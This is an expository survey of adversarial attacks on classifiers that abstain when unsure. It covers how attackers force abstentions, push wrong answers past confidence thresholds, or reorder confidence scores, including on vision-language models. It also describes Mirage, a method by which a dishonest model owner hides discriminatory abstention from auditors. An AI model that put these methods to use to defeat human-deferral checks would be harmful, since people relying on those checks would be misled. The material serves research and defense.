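# Robustness of Selective Classifiers with a Reject Option under Adversarial Attack

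## Classifiers that may abstain, and how attacks on them are scored

A selective classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input only when its confidence is high enough, whereas an ordinary classifier labels every input. When its confidence is too low, a selective classifier abstains, usually so that a person or a slower, more reliable system can take the case. The idea goes back to work by Chow in 1957, and it appeals most where a wrong answer is far worse than no answer, as in medical diagnosis or driving.

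An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it. A person may not notice the change. A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low might avoid some of these errors. But its confidence also depends on the input, so an attacker can look for a change that produces a wrong label with high confidence.

Attacks, certificates and theorems provide evidence of different strengths about whether abstention still works under such attacks. A successful attack proves only that one defense can fail. A certificate proves that, for a given model and input, no change up to a stated size can cause a stated failure. A theorem covers every classifier that meets its conditions. All three depend on a definition of failure, and classifiers that may abstain have several possible definitions, which can give very different scores for the same model.

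### A predictor, a score and a threshold

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a pair (h, g). Here h is an ordinary classifier and g is a function that gives each input a confidence score. With a threshold τ, the pair works as follows:

(h, g)(x) = h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, and ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ stands for abstention. Any number can serve as the score. The most common choice is the largest softmax probability. The last layer of a neural network usually produces one positive number per class, and these numbers sum to 1; the label is the class with the largest number, and the score is that number itself. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this score the softmax response. Other scores average the outputs of several separately trained networks, or measure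 how much a prediction varies when parts of the network drop out at random.

Two quantities describe the result on a test set of N inputs with true labels y:

coverage = (number of inputs with g(x) ≥ τ) / N

selective risk = (number of inputs with g(x) ≥ τ and h(x) ≠ y) / (number of inputs with g(x) ≥ τ)

Coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, also lowers the risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right on about 93.5% of images when it answered every one. With the threshold set for a risk of at most 1%, the network answered 78.6% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0%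 and got 4.86% of those wrong.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) states the two usual ways to set the threshold as separate problems. One is to fix a target risk and find the highest coverage that respects it, and the other is to fix a target coverage and find the lowest risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv fixed the risk. They sorted about 5,000 labeled images by confidence and ran a binary search over candidate thresholds. At each candidate, they counted the errors among the accepted images and computed an upper bound on the true error rate. The probability that the true risk exceeds the bound at the final threshold is below one in a thousand, provided that later inputs come from the same distribution as the 5,000 images. An attacker violates this condition, but the threshold set on clean images stays the same.

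Sweeping the threshold from strict to lenient traces the risk-coverage curve, which shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give a typical curve for CIFAR-10, with an error of about 5% when the network classifies every input and about 0.5% when it classifies only the 80% with the highest confidence. The area under the curve (AURC) is the mean selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. They propose AUGRC, which averages the share of *all* inputs that are both accepted and wrong.

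These curves depend only on the order of the scores. Applying the same increasing function to every score and to the threshold does not change which inputs the classifier answers. Rabanser and Papernot therefore conclude that this kind of recalibration, which adjusts scores so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, does little for selective classification, because it rarely changes how inputs are ranked. They compare classifiers with an ideal ranking that puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. With that ranking, a network with 93.5% accuracy could answer 93.5% of inputs without error. The real network answered 78.6% at 1% error. Bad ranking accounts for part of such shortfalls, and an attacker can worsen the ranking without changing any label.

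### What the attacker may change and know

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim.

The attacker usually has a perturbation budget, ε, and may replace an input x with any x′ within distance ε of x. The set of all such x′ is the ε-ball around x, written B(x, ε) below. For images, the distance is often the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 then lets the attacker shift each value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same ℓ2 norm as a tiny change to all of them. Keeping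 ε small is meant to ensure that the true label stays the same throughout the ball.

Carlini and colleagues call this model "highly limited", since a real attacker trying to get past a malware filter must keep the malware working but has no reason to keep the change small. They still defend the model because a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. However, a classifier that withstands small bounded changes may still fail against realistic ones.

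A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker can only send queries and observe the answers, which may be probabilities or only labels. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, following the principle in cryptography that only the key may be secret. Randomness drawn afresh for each input may count as such a key. For a selective classifier, the principle means that the attacker knows the confidence score and the threshold.

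The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original input or at a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

x(k+1) = Π( x(k) + a · sign(∇L(x(k), y)) )

L is a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the true label y. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. The attacker takes a small step of size a in that direction, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Adversarial training, a defense, also uses PGD. Each training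 step perturbs the images with it and then adjusts the model to label them correctly.

PGD with the usual loss optimizes the wrong objective for causing errors in a selective classifier. It minimizes the probability of the true label, so the search can easily end at a point where no label has a high probability and the classifier abstains. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) therefore use PGD to maximize the highest probability of any wrong label. They also had to change the search so that it keeps a step only if the step improves the objective, and otherwise reduces the step size. This search needed up to 1,000 iterations on a model trained to have low confidence on perturbed images, whereas 200 were enough on an ordinary adversarially trained model.

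This is an example of an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term only for attacks designed after the defense is fully specified, by an adversary who knows its details and is restricted only by the threat model. Effective adaptive attacks are hard to design. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

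The measured error also depends on how results are combined across attacks. Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack, with 84 restarts in total, on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and kept the most confident error for each image. The strongest single run produced an error rate of 23.6% on their low-confidence model, while taking the worst case for each image raised it to 39.1%. The same change raised the error rate of a model with ordinary adversarial training only from 52.1% to 56.0%. A robust error measured with attacks is therefore a lower bound, and for a model that relies on abstention it may be far below the true error.

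### Three attacker goals

The attacker's most obvious goal is *wrong acceptance*, in which the classifier gives a wrong answer with enough confidence to pass the threshold. The attacker can start from an input that the classifier would have answered correctly or from one on which it would have abstained. A defender does better to abstain on likely errors, whether or not the input has been altered, than on everything that looks altered. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) argues against abstaining on every altered input because adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 still label more than half of attacked images correctly, and those correct answers would be lost.

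An attacker may instead want *forced abstention*, in which the classifier abstains on an input it would have answered correctly. This produces no wrong label, but a driver has to take the wheel or a specialist has to read a routine scan, and the system becomes useless if this happens often enough. When the system can defer to several experts, the attacker may also care who gets the case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) studies systems in which a separate component assigns each query to the model or to an expert. It distinguishes attacks that send the query to any unintended recipient from attacks that send it to one the attacker has chosen.

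Forcing an abstention is often easier than causing a wrong acceptance. This holds for a network whose outputs vary continuously with its input and which abstains when its softmax response is below a threshold greater than 1/2. If an attacker can move a correctly answered input to a confident wrong label, the probability of the true label falls from above 1/2 to below it along the straight line between the two inputs. At some point on that line it equals 1/2, so no other label can exceed 1/2 and the classifier abstains. Forcing an abstention therefore requires a smaller change than reaching that wrong acceptance.

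The remaining goal, *reordering*, leaves the predicted labels unchanged but changes how they rank by confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a classifier of cats and dogs. The attacker moves correctly classified pictures toward the boundary between the classes without crossing it, which lowers their confidence, and moves misclassified pictures away from it, which raises theirs. Accuracy over all inputs stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. The necessary changes are small because no picture has to cross the boundary. The attack can also partly succeed, since moving even one error above a correct prediction makes the ranking worse. In the worst possible order, every error ranks above every correct prediction. For EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier they examined on the large ImageNet dataset, the most confident 22% of answers would then all be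 wrong.

With a fixed threshold, reordering amounts to the other two goals, except that it may not change any label. A mislabeled picture whose score rises above the threshold is wrongly accepted, and the classifier is forced to abstain on a correctly labeled one whose score falls below it.

### Four ways to define robust error

Write f for the whole selective classifier, so that f(x) is either a label or ⊥. Let 1{...} equal 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if not, and let E stand for the average over inputs x with true labels y. The *standard robust error*, which predates the interest in abstention, is

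R(ε) = E( max of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} over x′ in B(x, ε) ).

An input counts as a failure if the classifier outputs anything other than the true label at any point in the input's ball. Since ⊥ is not the true label, abstaining counts as a mistake, and the option to abstain cannot improve a classifier's score.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a more lenient measure, the *robust error with detection*:

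R_det(ε) = E( max of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} over x′ in B(x, ε) ).

Here the classifier must label the unaltered input correctly, but on altered versions it may give the true label or abstain. Without the requirement on the unaltered input, a classifier that always abstains would have a robust error of zero.

The two measures disagree completely about abstaining on a slightly altered input. One treats it as an error however large the change, and the other forgives it however small. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, who introduced costs for abstaining on perturbed inputs, connect them by a parameter α between 0 and 1:

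R(ε, α) = E( 1 if f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x, αε), or f(x″) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x″ in B(x, ε); 0 otherwise ).

The classifier must be correct within the inner ball of radius αε, but between the inner and outer radii it may also abstain. The formula reduces to the robust error with detection at α = 0, where the inner ball contains only the input itself, and to the standard robust error at α = 1. The *robustness curve* plots one minus the formula's error against α. It never rises as α grows, and a steep drop near α = 0 indicates that the classifier abstains under very small perturbations.

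If one is willing to put a price on abstaining, a single number will do. Let c(r) be the cost, between 0 and 1, of abstaining on an input that the attacker has moved by a distance r. The *total robust loss* is

L(ε, c) = E( max over x′ in B(x, ε) of: 1 if f(x′) is a wrong label; c(r) if f(x′) = ⊥, with r the distance from x to x′; 0 if f(x′) = y ).

The attacker picks whichever outcome penalizes the defender most. Abstaining on an input moved by a distance r carries a penalty c(r). With a *step* penalty, c(r) is 1 up to a distance α₀ε and 0 beyond it. With a *ramp* penalty, c(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls from 1 on an unaltered input to 0 at the edge of the ball. The fall is linear when t = 1 and is faster at small distances when t is larger. The loss can be computed from the values of R(ε, α). It equals R(ε, α₀) for the step penalty and the unweighted average of R(ε, α) over all α for the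 linear ramp. Publishing the curve of R(ε, α) therefore lets readers compute the loss for a penalty they choose themselves.

### Ten inputs, scored each way

These numbers can be far apart. Suppose a selective classifier receives ten inputs, and an attacker with budget ε can affect them as follows.

| Inputs | Without attack | Worst the attacker can do | Standard robust error | Robust error with detection | If the attacker seeks wrong acceptances |
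|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | correct | nothing | no failure | no failure | answered, correct |
| 4, 5 | correct | force an abstention | failure | no failure | answered, correct |
| 6, 7 | correct | cause a wrong acceptance | failure | failure | answered, wrong |
| 8 | wrong, accepted | already wrong | failure | failure | answered, wrong |
| 9 | abstains | cause a wrong acceptance | failure | failure | answered, wrong |
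| 10 | abstains | nothing, it always abstains | failure | failure | abstains |

Without an attack, the classifier answers eight of the ten inputs and gets one wrong, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1/8, or 12.5%. The standard robust error is 70%, since only inputs 1 to 3 keep the right label throughout their balls. The robust error with detection is 50%, because the forced abstentions on inputs 4 and 5 don't count as errors.

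The robustness curve also depends on the smallest change that forces each of those abstentions. Suppose it is 0.3ε for input 4 and 0.8ε for input 5. Then R(ε, α) is 50% for α below 0.3, 60% from 0.3 up to 0.8, and 70% from 0.8 on. A step cost with α₀ = 0.5 gives a total robust loss of 60%. Under the straight ramp, input 4 adds 0.7, input 5 adds 0.2 and the five certain failures add 1 each, for a total of 5.9 out of 10, or 59%.

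Now suppose the attacker tries to cause wrong acceptances and leaves an input unchanged when it cannot cause one. Inputs 6, 7 and 9 join input 8 as confident errors, so the classifier answers nine inputs and gets four of them wrong. Coverage rises from 80% to 90%, and selective risk rises from 12.5% to 4/9, about 44%.

Before the attack, the classifier abstained on input 9, and in a hospital the case would have gone to a doctor. After the attack, the classifier gives it a confident wrong label, and perhaps nobody looks at it again. The option to abstain exists to prevent this failure, yet robust error with detection is the same whether or not the attack can cause it, because the measure already counts every abstention on a clean input as a failure. If the attack could not end the abstention on input 9, as it cannot on input 10, robust error with detection would still be 50%, but selective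 risk under attack would fall to 3/8, or 37.5%.

Selective risk under attack depends on what the attacker does with the remaining inputs. An attacker who also forces abstentions on inputs 4 and 5 removes two correct answers from the denominator. Four of the seven remaining answers are then wrong, giving a selective risk of 57% at 70% coverage. Against a softmax classifier with a threshold above 1/2, an attacker who wants only abstentions can force them on inputs 4 to 7. That leaves four answers, one of them wrong. The selective risk of 25% makes this attack look mild, but coverage is only 40%. Selective risk should therefore be reported together with coverage and the attacker's goal.

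Stutz and colleagues avoid part of this ambiguity with a fixed formula, the *confidence-thresholded robust error*. The numerator counts the inputs for which some allowed change leads to a wrong acceptance. The denominator counts the inputs for which some allowed change, including no change at all, leads to any answer that passes the threshold. In the example this again gives 4/9. However, the denominator can make a classifier look more robust than it is. If some change made input 10 pass the threshold with the correct label, the figure would drop to 4/10, although no attacker would make that change.

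The threshold also needs a constraint, since a classifier that answered only input 1 would have a selective risk of zero under any attack. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) define the goal as the lowest selective risk under attack subject to a minimum coverage under attack. The example suggests some caution with that minimum, because an attack can raise coverage by turning abstentions into errors. Stutz and colleagues set their threshold on clean data alone, so that the classifier abstains on at most 1% of the clean inputs it labels correctly, a rate that an attacker cannot inflate.

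The choice of measure can change which defense ranks higher. Sournac and colleagues compared six existing methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In one set of runs, a method called IKL-AT labeled 55.4% of the attacked images correctly and another, TRADES-AWP, 52.4%. But with thresholds set for a selective risk of 5% under attack, IKL-AT could answer only 23% of the images, and TRADES-AWP 26%. The gap in accuracy is about as large as the spread between training runs of TRADES-AWP, so the reversal is weak evidence about these two methods. Models that were more accurate under attack also tended to have a better AUGRC in the same tests, with exceptions. The evidence for low coverage is stronger. To keep errors to 5% of the images it answers, either model would have to abstain on roughly three quarters of the attacked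 images. AutoAttack is designed to change the label, without regard to the threshold, so an attack that maximized confidence in the wrong label could reduce coverage further.

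## Attack experiments on confidence scores without a defense

A confidence threshold can catch an attack designed only to change the label. Such attacks often search for the smallest change that works and stop once the input crosses the boundary between two classes. Just past that boundary, no label has a probability much above 1/2, so a classifier that answers only at 90% confidence or more will abstain.

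To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to push the input further. A two-class example shows roughly how much further. Let m be the raw output (logit) for the right class minus the raw output for the wrong one. The softmax then gives the right class the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

If the classifier is linear, m falls in proportion to the distance the attacker moves the input. An input that the classifier labels correctly with 99% confidence has m = 4.6, and its label changes at the distance d where m reaches zero.

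| Result of the attack | m | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| right label, confidence down to 90% | 2.2 | 0.5d |
| label changes | 0 | d |
| wrong label with 90% confidence | −2.2 | 1.5d |
| wrong label with 99% confidence | −4.6 | 2d |

Deep networks are not linear, so the real distances differ, but a two-class network whose outputs vary continuously passes these points in the same order.

*SafetyNet* (2017) gives an early example of a confidence threshold that rejected many adversarial images and few unaltered ones. However, the attacks also had to get past a separate detector, which left the adversarial images with low confidence in the wrong label and made them easy for the threshold to reject.

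An attacker who knows the rejection threshold can keep perturbing an input until the model is confident enough in a wrong label to accept it. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tests its own defense with an attack that uses the whole perturbation budget to lower the output for the true class and raise the strongest wrong one. Chen and colleagues use one attack to seek high-confidence errors and another to force abstentions. Attacks that don't aim for high confidence can also produce confident errors, because many of them use the full budget instead of stopping at the decision boundary. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) ran three attacks on CLIP, a model that labels images by comparing them with text descriptions. On most of 16 datasets, the attacks lowered both accuracy and the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the model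 spreads probability over the labels. CLIP was therefore more certain under attack than on clean images, while making more mistakes. Confident errors also help explain the low coverage that Sournac and colleagues measured under AutoAttack.

### Attack on Confidence Estimation

The first row of the table does not require a wrong label. Galil and El-Yaniv used this possibility in their Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), the reordering attack described earlier, which lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones without changing any label. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits them with the first attack on a measure of uncertainty.

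For each image, the attacker computes how the confidence in the predicted label changes with each pixel. The attacker then shifts every pixel by ε, in the direction that lowers the confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If this changes the label, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, the attacker leaves the original image unmodified. The attack needs one gradient computation per image, whereas PGD needs one per step.

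Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In the white-box tests, the largest ε was 0.005 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a little more than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. In the black-box tests, ε went up to 0.05. The attacker could query the target network only for its labels and computed the gradients on ten separately trained ResNet50 networks.

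The table gives AURC, the mean selective risk over all coverages, in percent. The last column gives the AURC for the worst possible ranking, in which every error has higher confidence than every correct prediction. With this ranking, a network with error rate e has a selective risk of 1 up to coverage e and e/c at any larger coverage c, so its AURC is e(1 + ln(1/e)).

| Network | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
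|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 | 31.8 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7 | 36.0 | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| VGG16 | 8.1 | 29.8 | 57.2 | 61.7 |

The white-box attack on EfficientNet-B0 raised the AURC to 55.3%, within half a percentage point of the worst value possible at the model's error rate. The risk-coverage curve in the ACE paper shows that almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The paper's introduction understates this by describing "approximately 20%" of the most confident predictions as wrong, which doesn't fit the AURC. The black-box attack did the most damage to ResNet50, probably because the attacker's own networks had the same architecture.

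Even at a much smaller ε of 0.0005, the AURC of EfficientNet-B0 rose to 29.2%. This ε is about an eighth of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so rounding would erase the change. To avoid the rounding, an attacker would need to feed numbers directly into the network.

More elaborate confidence scores helped only against weak attacks. An ensemble of five ResNet50 networks had an AURC of 15.5% at ε = 0.0005, compared with 26.9% for a single network. At ε = 0.005, the ensemble's AURC was 52.3%, nearly as bad as the single network's. Galil and El-Yaniv also compared two attacks on MobileNetV2 with MC-dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The AURC rose from 9.4% to 58.8% when the attack targeted the MC-dropout score, and to 62.3% when it targeted the plain softmax response.

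The softmax was also the better target against SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide whether to answer. On CIFAR-10, one version answered 77.8% of the images and got 0.67% of those wrong. At the same coverage, this error rate rose to 7.7% when the attacker targeted the deciding output and to 8.3% when the attacker targeted the softmax. An attacker may therefore not need to know which of these scores a system uses.

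All these figures compare attacked images with one another at a chosen coverage, as if the operator reset the threshold after the attack. If the threshold were fixed before the attack, part of the damage would appear as lower coverage.

ACE's main limitation is that the attacker must know the true labels, or at least which predictions are wrong. Labeling a single photograph is easy, but an attack on thousands of inputs needs thousands of labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest replacing the labels with the predictions of another accurate model. They also note that some attackers would not care whether the predictions are correct. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it approves a loan and lower it whenever it declines one.

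### Pushing every score the same way

An attacker who raises all confidence scores, or lowers them all, does not need the true labels either. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls these overconfidence and underconfidence attacks. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested both, along with an attack that moves each image's confidence toward a random value and a maximum miscalibration attack. The maximum miscalibration attack has the same aim as ACE and is the only one of the four that needs the true labels. None of the four changes the predicted label.

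The study measures damage by the expected calibration error (ECE). This is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, averaged over the groups and weighted by group size. These results are for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacker could see the networks' output probabilities but not their gradients. ResNet-50 classified 88.1% of the images correctly, and the vision transformer (ViT) classified 93.5% correctly.

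| Attack | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: mean confidence | ViT: ECE | ViT: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.052 | 91.6% | 0.064 | 88.2% |
| underconfidence | 0.540 | 46.5% | 0.572 | 40.4% |
| overconfidence | 0.124 | 99.6% | 0.043 | 97.4% |
| random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% | 0.549 | 47.1% |
| maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50.2% | 0.616 | 43.1% |

Half of the underconfidence attacks on ResNet-50 needed no more than about 43 queries. The attacks are reported as successful at ε = 0.05 and below, but 0.05 is about 13/255, which is larger than the 8/255 budget common in other work.

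ECE is a poor guide to how much an attack harms a selective classifier. The overconfidence attack looks mild by ECE, and it even improved the score of the ViT, which had been underconfident. But with ResNet-50's mean confidence at 99.6%, at most about 4% of the images can fall below a threshold of 90%. The classifier would answer nearly everything, including most of the 11.9% of images it gets wrong. The underconfidence attack would make the same classifier abstain on at least 48% of the images, most of which it labels correctly.

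Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet-50 images with about 90% confidence, lowering it by ten percentage points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it toward 100% took 36.5. For the ViT, the averages were 20 and 884. The two-class formula explains part of this difference, because going from 90% to 80% changes m by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4. An attacker with few queries can therefore force abstentions more easily than confident errors.

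Obadinma and colleagues also tested three existing detectors of adversarial images and concluded that calibration attacks are hard to detect, though their results are more mixed than that. On CIFAR-100, one detector's score for telling attacked images from clean ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, fell from 90 against an ordinary black-box attack to 55 against maximum miscalibration. Another detector's score fell only from 99.8 to 89.4. On photographs of traffic signs, a third detector still scored 99 against the white-box version.

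Researchers have since applied such attacks to other kinds of classifier. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) tests them on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. The classifiers' calibration error grows with the attacker's budget. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack on classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. The attacker makes the set as large as possible, so the user learns little from it. The attacker does not need to know the classifier's threshold.

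### Vision-language models

In the most recent test, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four openly available models that answer written questions about an image. The models had 2 to 12 billion parameters, and the test used three sets of questions. The researchers altered only the image, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, saved it as an 8-bit image and discarded any version that changed any part of the model's answer. They tested seven confidence scores, including the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right.

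AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give 0.5. Across the twelve pairs of model and question set, the median AUROC of the seven confidence scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the median was 0.09 or lower for every pair. Only one of the 84 combinations of score, model and question set stayed above 0.5 under this attack, at 0.52, and its margin of error included 0.5.

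An attacker without the true labels also succeeded, which makes ACE's main limit less reassuring. This attacker used the model's confidence on the clean image to decide which way to push each score, lowering high scores and raising low ones. For the two scores tested, AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. This makes sense because completely reversing a score's ranking turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so 0.8 would become 0.2. An attacker without labels can therefore do more damage when the original score is more informative.

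Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested a fixed threshold, set so that the system accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attacked system accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected before the attack. When InternVL3.5 answered questions about which objects are in a picture, the attack reduced the accuracy of accepted answers from 74.4% to 18.2%. Half the answers in that test were correct, so accepting every answer would have given 50% accuracy.

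Asking a second model to judge the answers helped only while the attacker had no access to it. The second model's average AUROC was 0.66 on clean images and 0.57 on images altered to mislead the first model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the second model's score, and to 0.29 when the attacker had its gradients.

These attacks have practical limits. The attacker needs the answering model's parameters and must run a separate computation for every image, and the altered images did not work well on other models. Strong JPEG compression cut the range over which the attacker could move the scores by between a quarter and two thirds. With long answers, the classifiers trained on internal activations stayed above chance on two of the four models, and the study found no explanation. The study also did not test attacks on methods that compare several answers to the same question. For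 language models, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise found that attacks on stated confidence work about as well when the answer has to stay the same.

### When the owner of the model is the attacker

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest owner who trains the model to be unsure about chosen people, unlike the attackers so far, who were outsiders altering inputs. In its example, a lender wants to avoid a certain group without openly rejecting it. The model abstains on these applicants, and the lender sends them into a slow and demanding review. Many give up before they are rejected, so a regulator who counts rejections sees nothing unusual. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), includes the same work.

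Their method, Mirage, trains the model normally outside the chosen group. Inside it, the training target for a person with true label y, out of C possible labels, is

probability of y = ε + (1 − ε)/C, and probability of every other label = (1 − ε)/C.

Here ε sets how far the true label stays ahead, not the perturbation budget. With two labels and ε = 0.2, the target is 60% for the true label and 40% for the other. The prediction stays correct, but the classifier abstains if its confidence threshold is above 60%.

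In a test on loan data, Mirage targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvement, about 2% of the data. Accuracy within this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it. In another test, the researchers lowered a model's confidence in its age estimates for white men's faces, again with almost no change in accuracy, so an audit of accuracy would miss both attacks.

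An audit of calibration can find the manipulation, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. In the loan test, overall ECE rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but among predictions near the targeted confidence, the gap between accuracy and confidence was 0.11. Rabanser and colleagues add a cryptographic proof that the reported scores come from the deployed model, so the owner can keep the parameters secret but cannot fake the result. The proof took 0.42 seconds per person on the loan data and over five minutes per face. The audit fails if its test data contain too few people from the targeted group, and a bad result does not prove intent, since models that nobody has manipulated can also be badly calibrated.

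The success rates in these experiments describe what happens once an attack is under way, because the researchers chose the models, gave the attacker access and altered the inputs or the training themselves. The rates do not measure how often anyone manipulates confidence in practice. Estimating that would require records from deployed systems. Attacks may be hard to detect in those records, because the labels look normal and a forced abstention looks like ordinary caution.

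## Proofs comparing robust abstention with robust classification

Tramèr proved that allowing a classifier to abstain on altered inputs gives it only a limited advantage, even though noticing that something is wrong seems easier than labeling the input correctly. If computing time doesn't matter, the largest changes a classifier can withstand at a given error rate are twice as large when it may abstain as when it must always answer.

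### From abstaining to classifying

The proof uses the robust error with detection, which forgives abstentions on altered inputs but not on clean ones. Tramèr calls a selective classifier judged by this measure a detector. Suppose a detector D has a clean error of a, counting abstentions as errors, and a robust error with detection of b at budget ε. Then there is an ordinary classifier C with a clean error of at most a and a standard robust error of at most b at budget ε/2. It labels an input z in three steps:

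1. Run D on z. If D returns a label, return the same label.
2. If D abstains, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that D labels, and return that label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose D does not fail on a clean input x with true label y. Then D labels x correctly, and it returns y or abstains at every point within ε of x. The attacker moves x to some point z at most ε/2 away.

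- If D labels z, the label is y, because z is within ε of x.
- If D abstains on z, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and D labels x.
- Any input w that the search finds is close enough to x for its label to be right. By the triangle inequality, d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so D's label for w is y.

C therefore returns y for every change up to ε/2. It can fail only on inputs where D fails at ε, so its robust error is at most b. On clean inputs, C repeats every label that D gives, so its clean error is at most a.

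Error-correcting codes show the same factor of two. If a code sends each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. When noise flips one or two of the bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is not a valid message. But choosing the nearer valid message corrects the error only if noise flipped a single bit. In Tramèr's proof, the clean inputs correspond to the valid messages, and the attacker's changes correspond to the noise.

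The construction needs no new training data, because C uses the finished detector unchanged. The theorem therefore preserves sample complexity (the number of training examples needed to reach a given error rate) but not computing time. For a deep network, step 2 is an optimization problem that Tramèr considers intractable, and if a gradient search missed the accepted inputs, C would output a guess.

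Because of this difference, limits from a shortage of data carry over to detectors, but limits from a shortage of computing time do not. If no classifier with a given clean accuracy can have a robust error below b at budget ε, then no detector with that clean accuracy can have a robust error with detection below b at 2ε. Tramèr applies this to a known trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but gives the detector's budget as ε/2, while the theorem supports only 2ε.

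The theorem can guarantee little for classifiers that abstain very often. Suppose a classifier abstains on 60% of clean inputs, labels the rest correctly, and never accepts a wrong label under attack. Its selective risk under attack is zero, but its robust error with detection is 60%. The theorem then guarantees only a classifier that gets at least 40% of inputs right at half the budget, which may be unremarkable.

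### From classifying to abstaining

The reduction also works in the other direction. Let C be an ordinary classifier with standard robust error b at budget ε/2. A detector D returns C's label for z if C gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of z, and abstains otherwise. D's robust error with detection at budget ε is at most b.

Suppose C correctly labels every input within ε/2 of a clean input x. Then D accepts x and labels it correctly. Suppose also that an attacker could move x to some z within ε of x that D accepts but labels wrongly. C would then give this wrong label to every input within ε/2 of z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so C would have to give it both the right label and the wrong one. This is a contradiction, so no such z exists.

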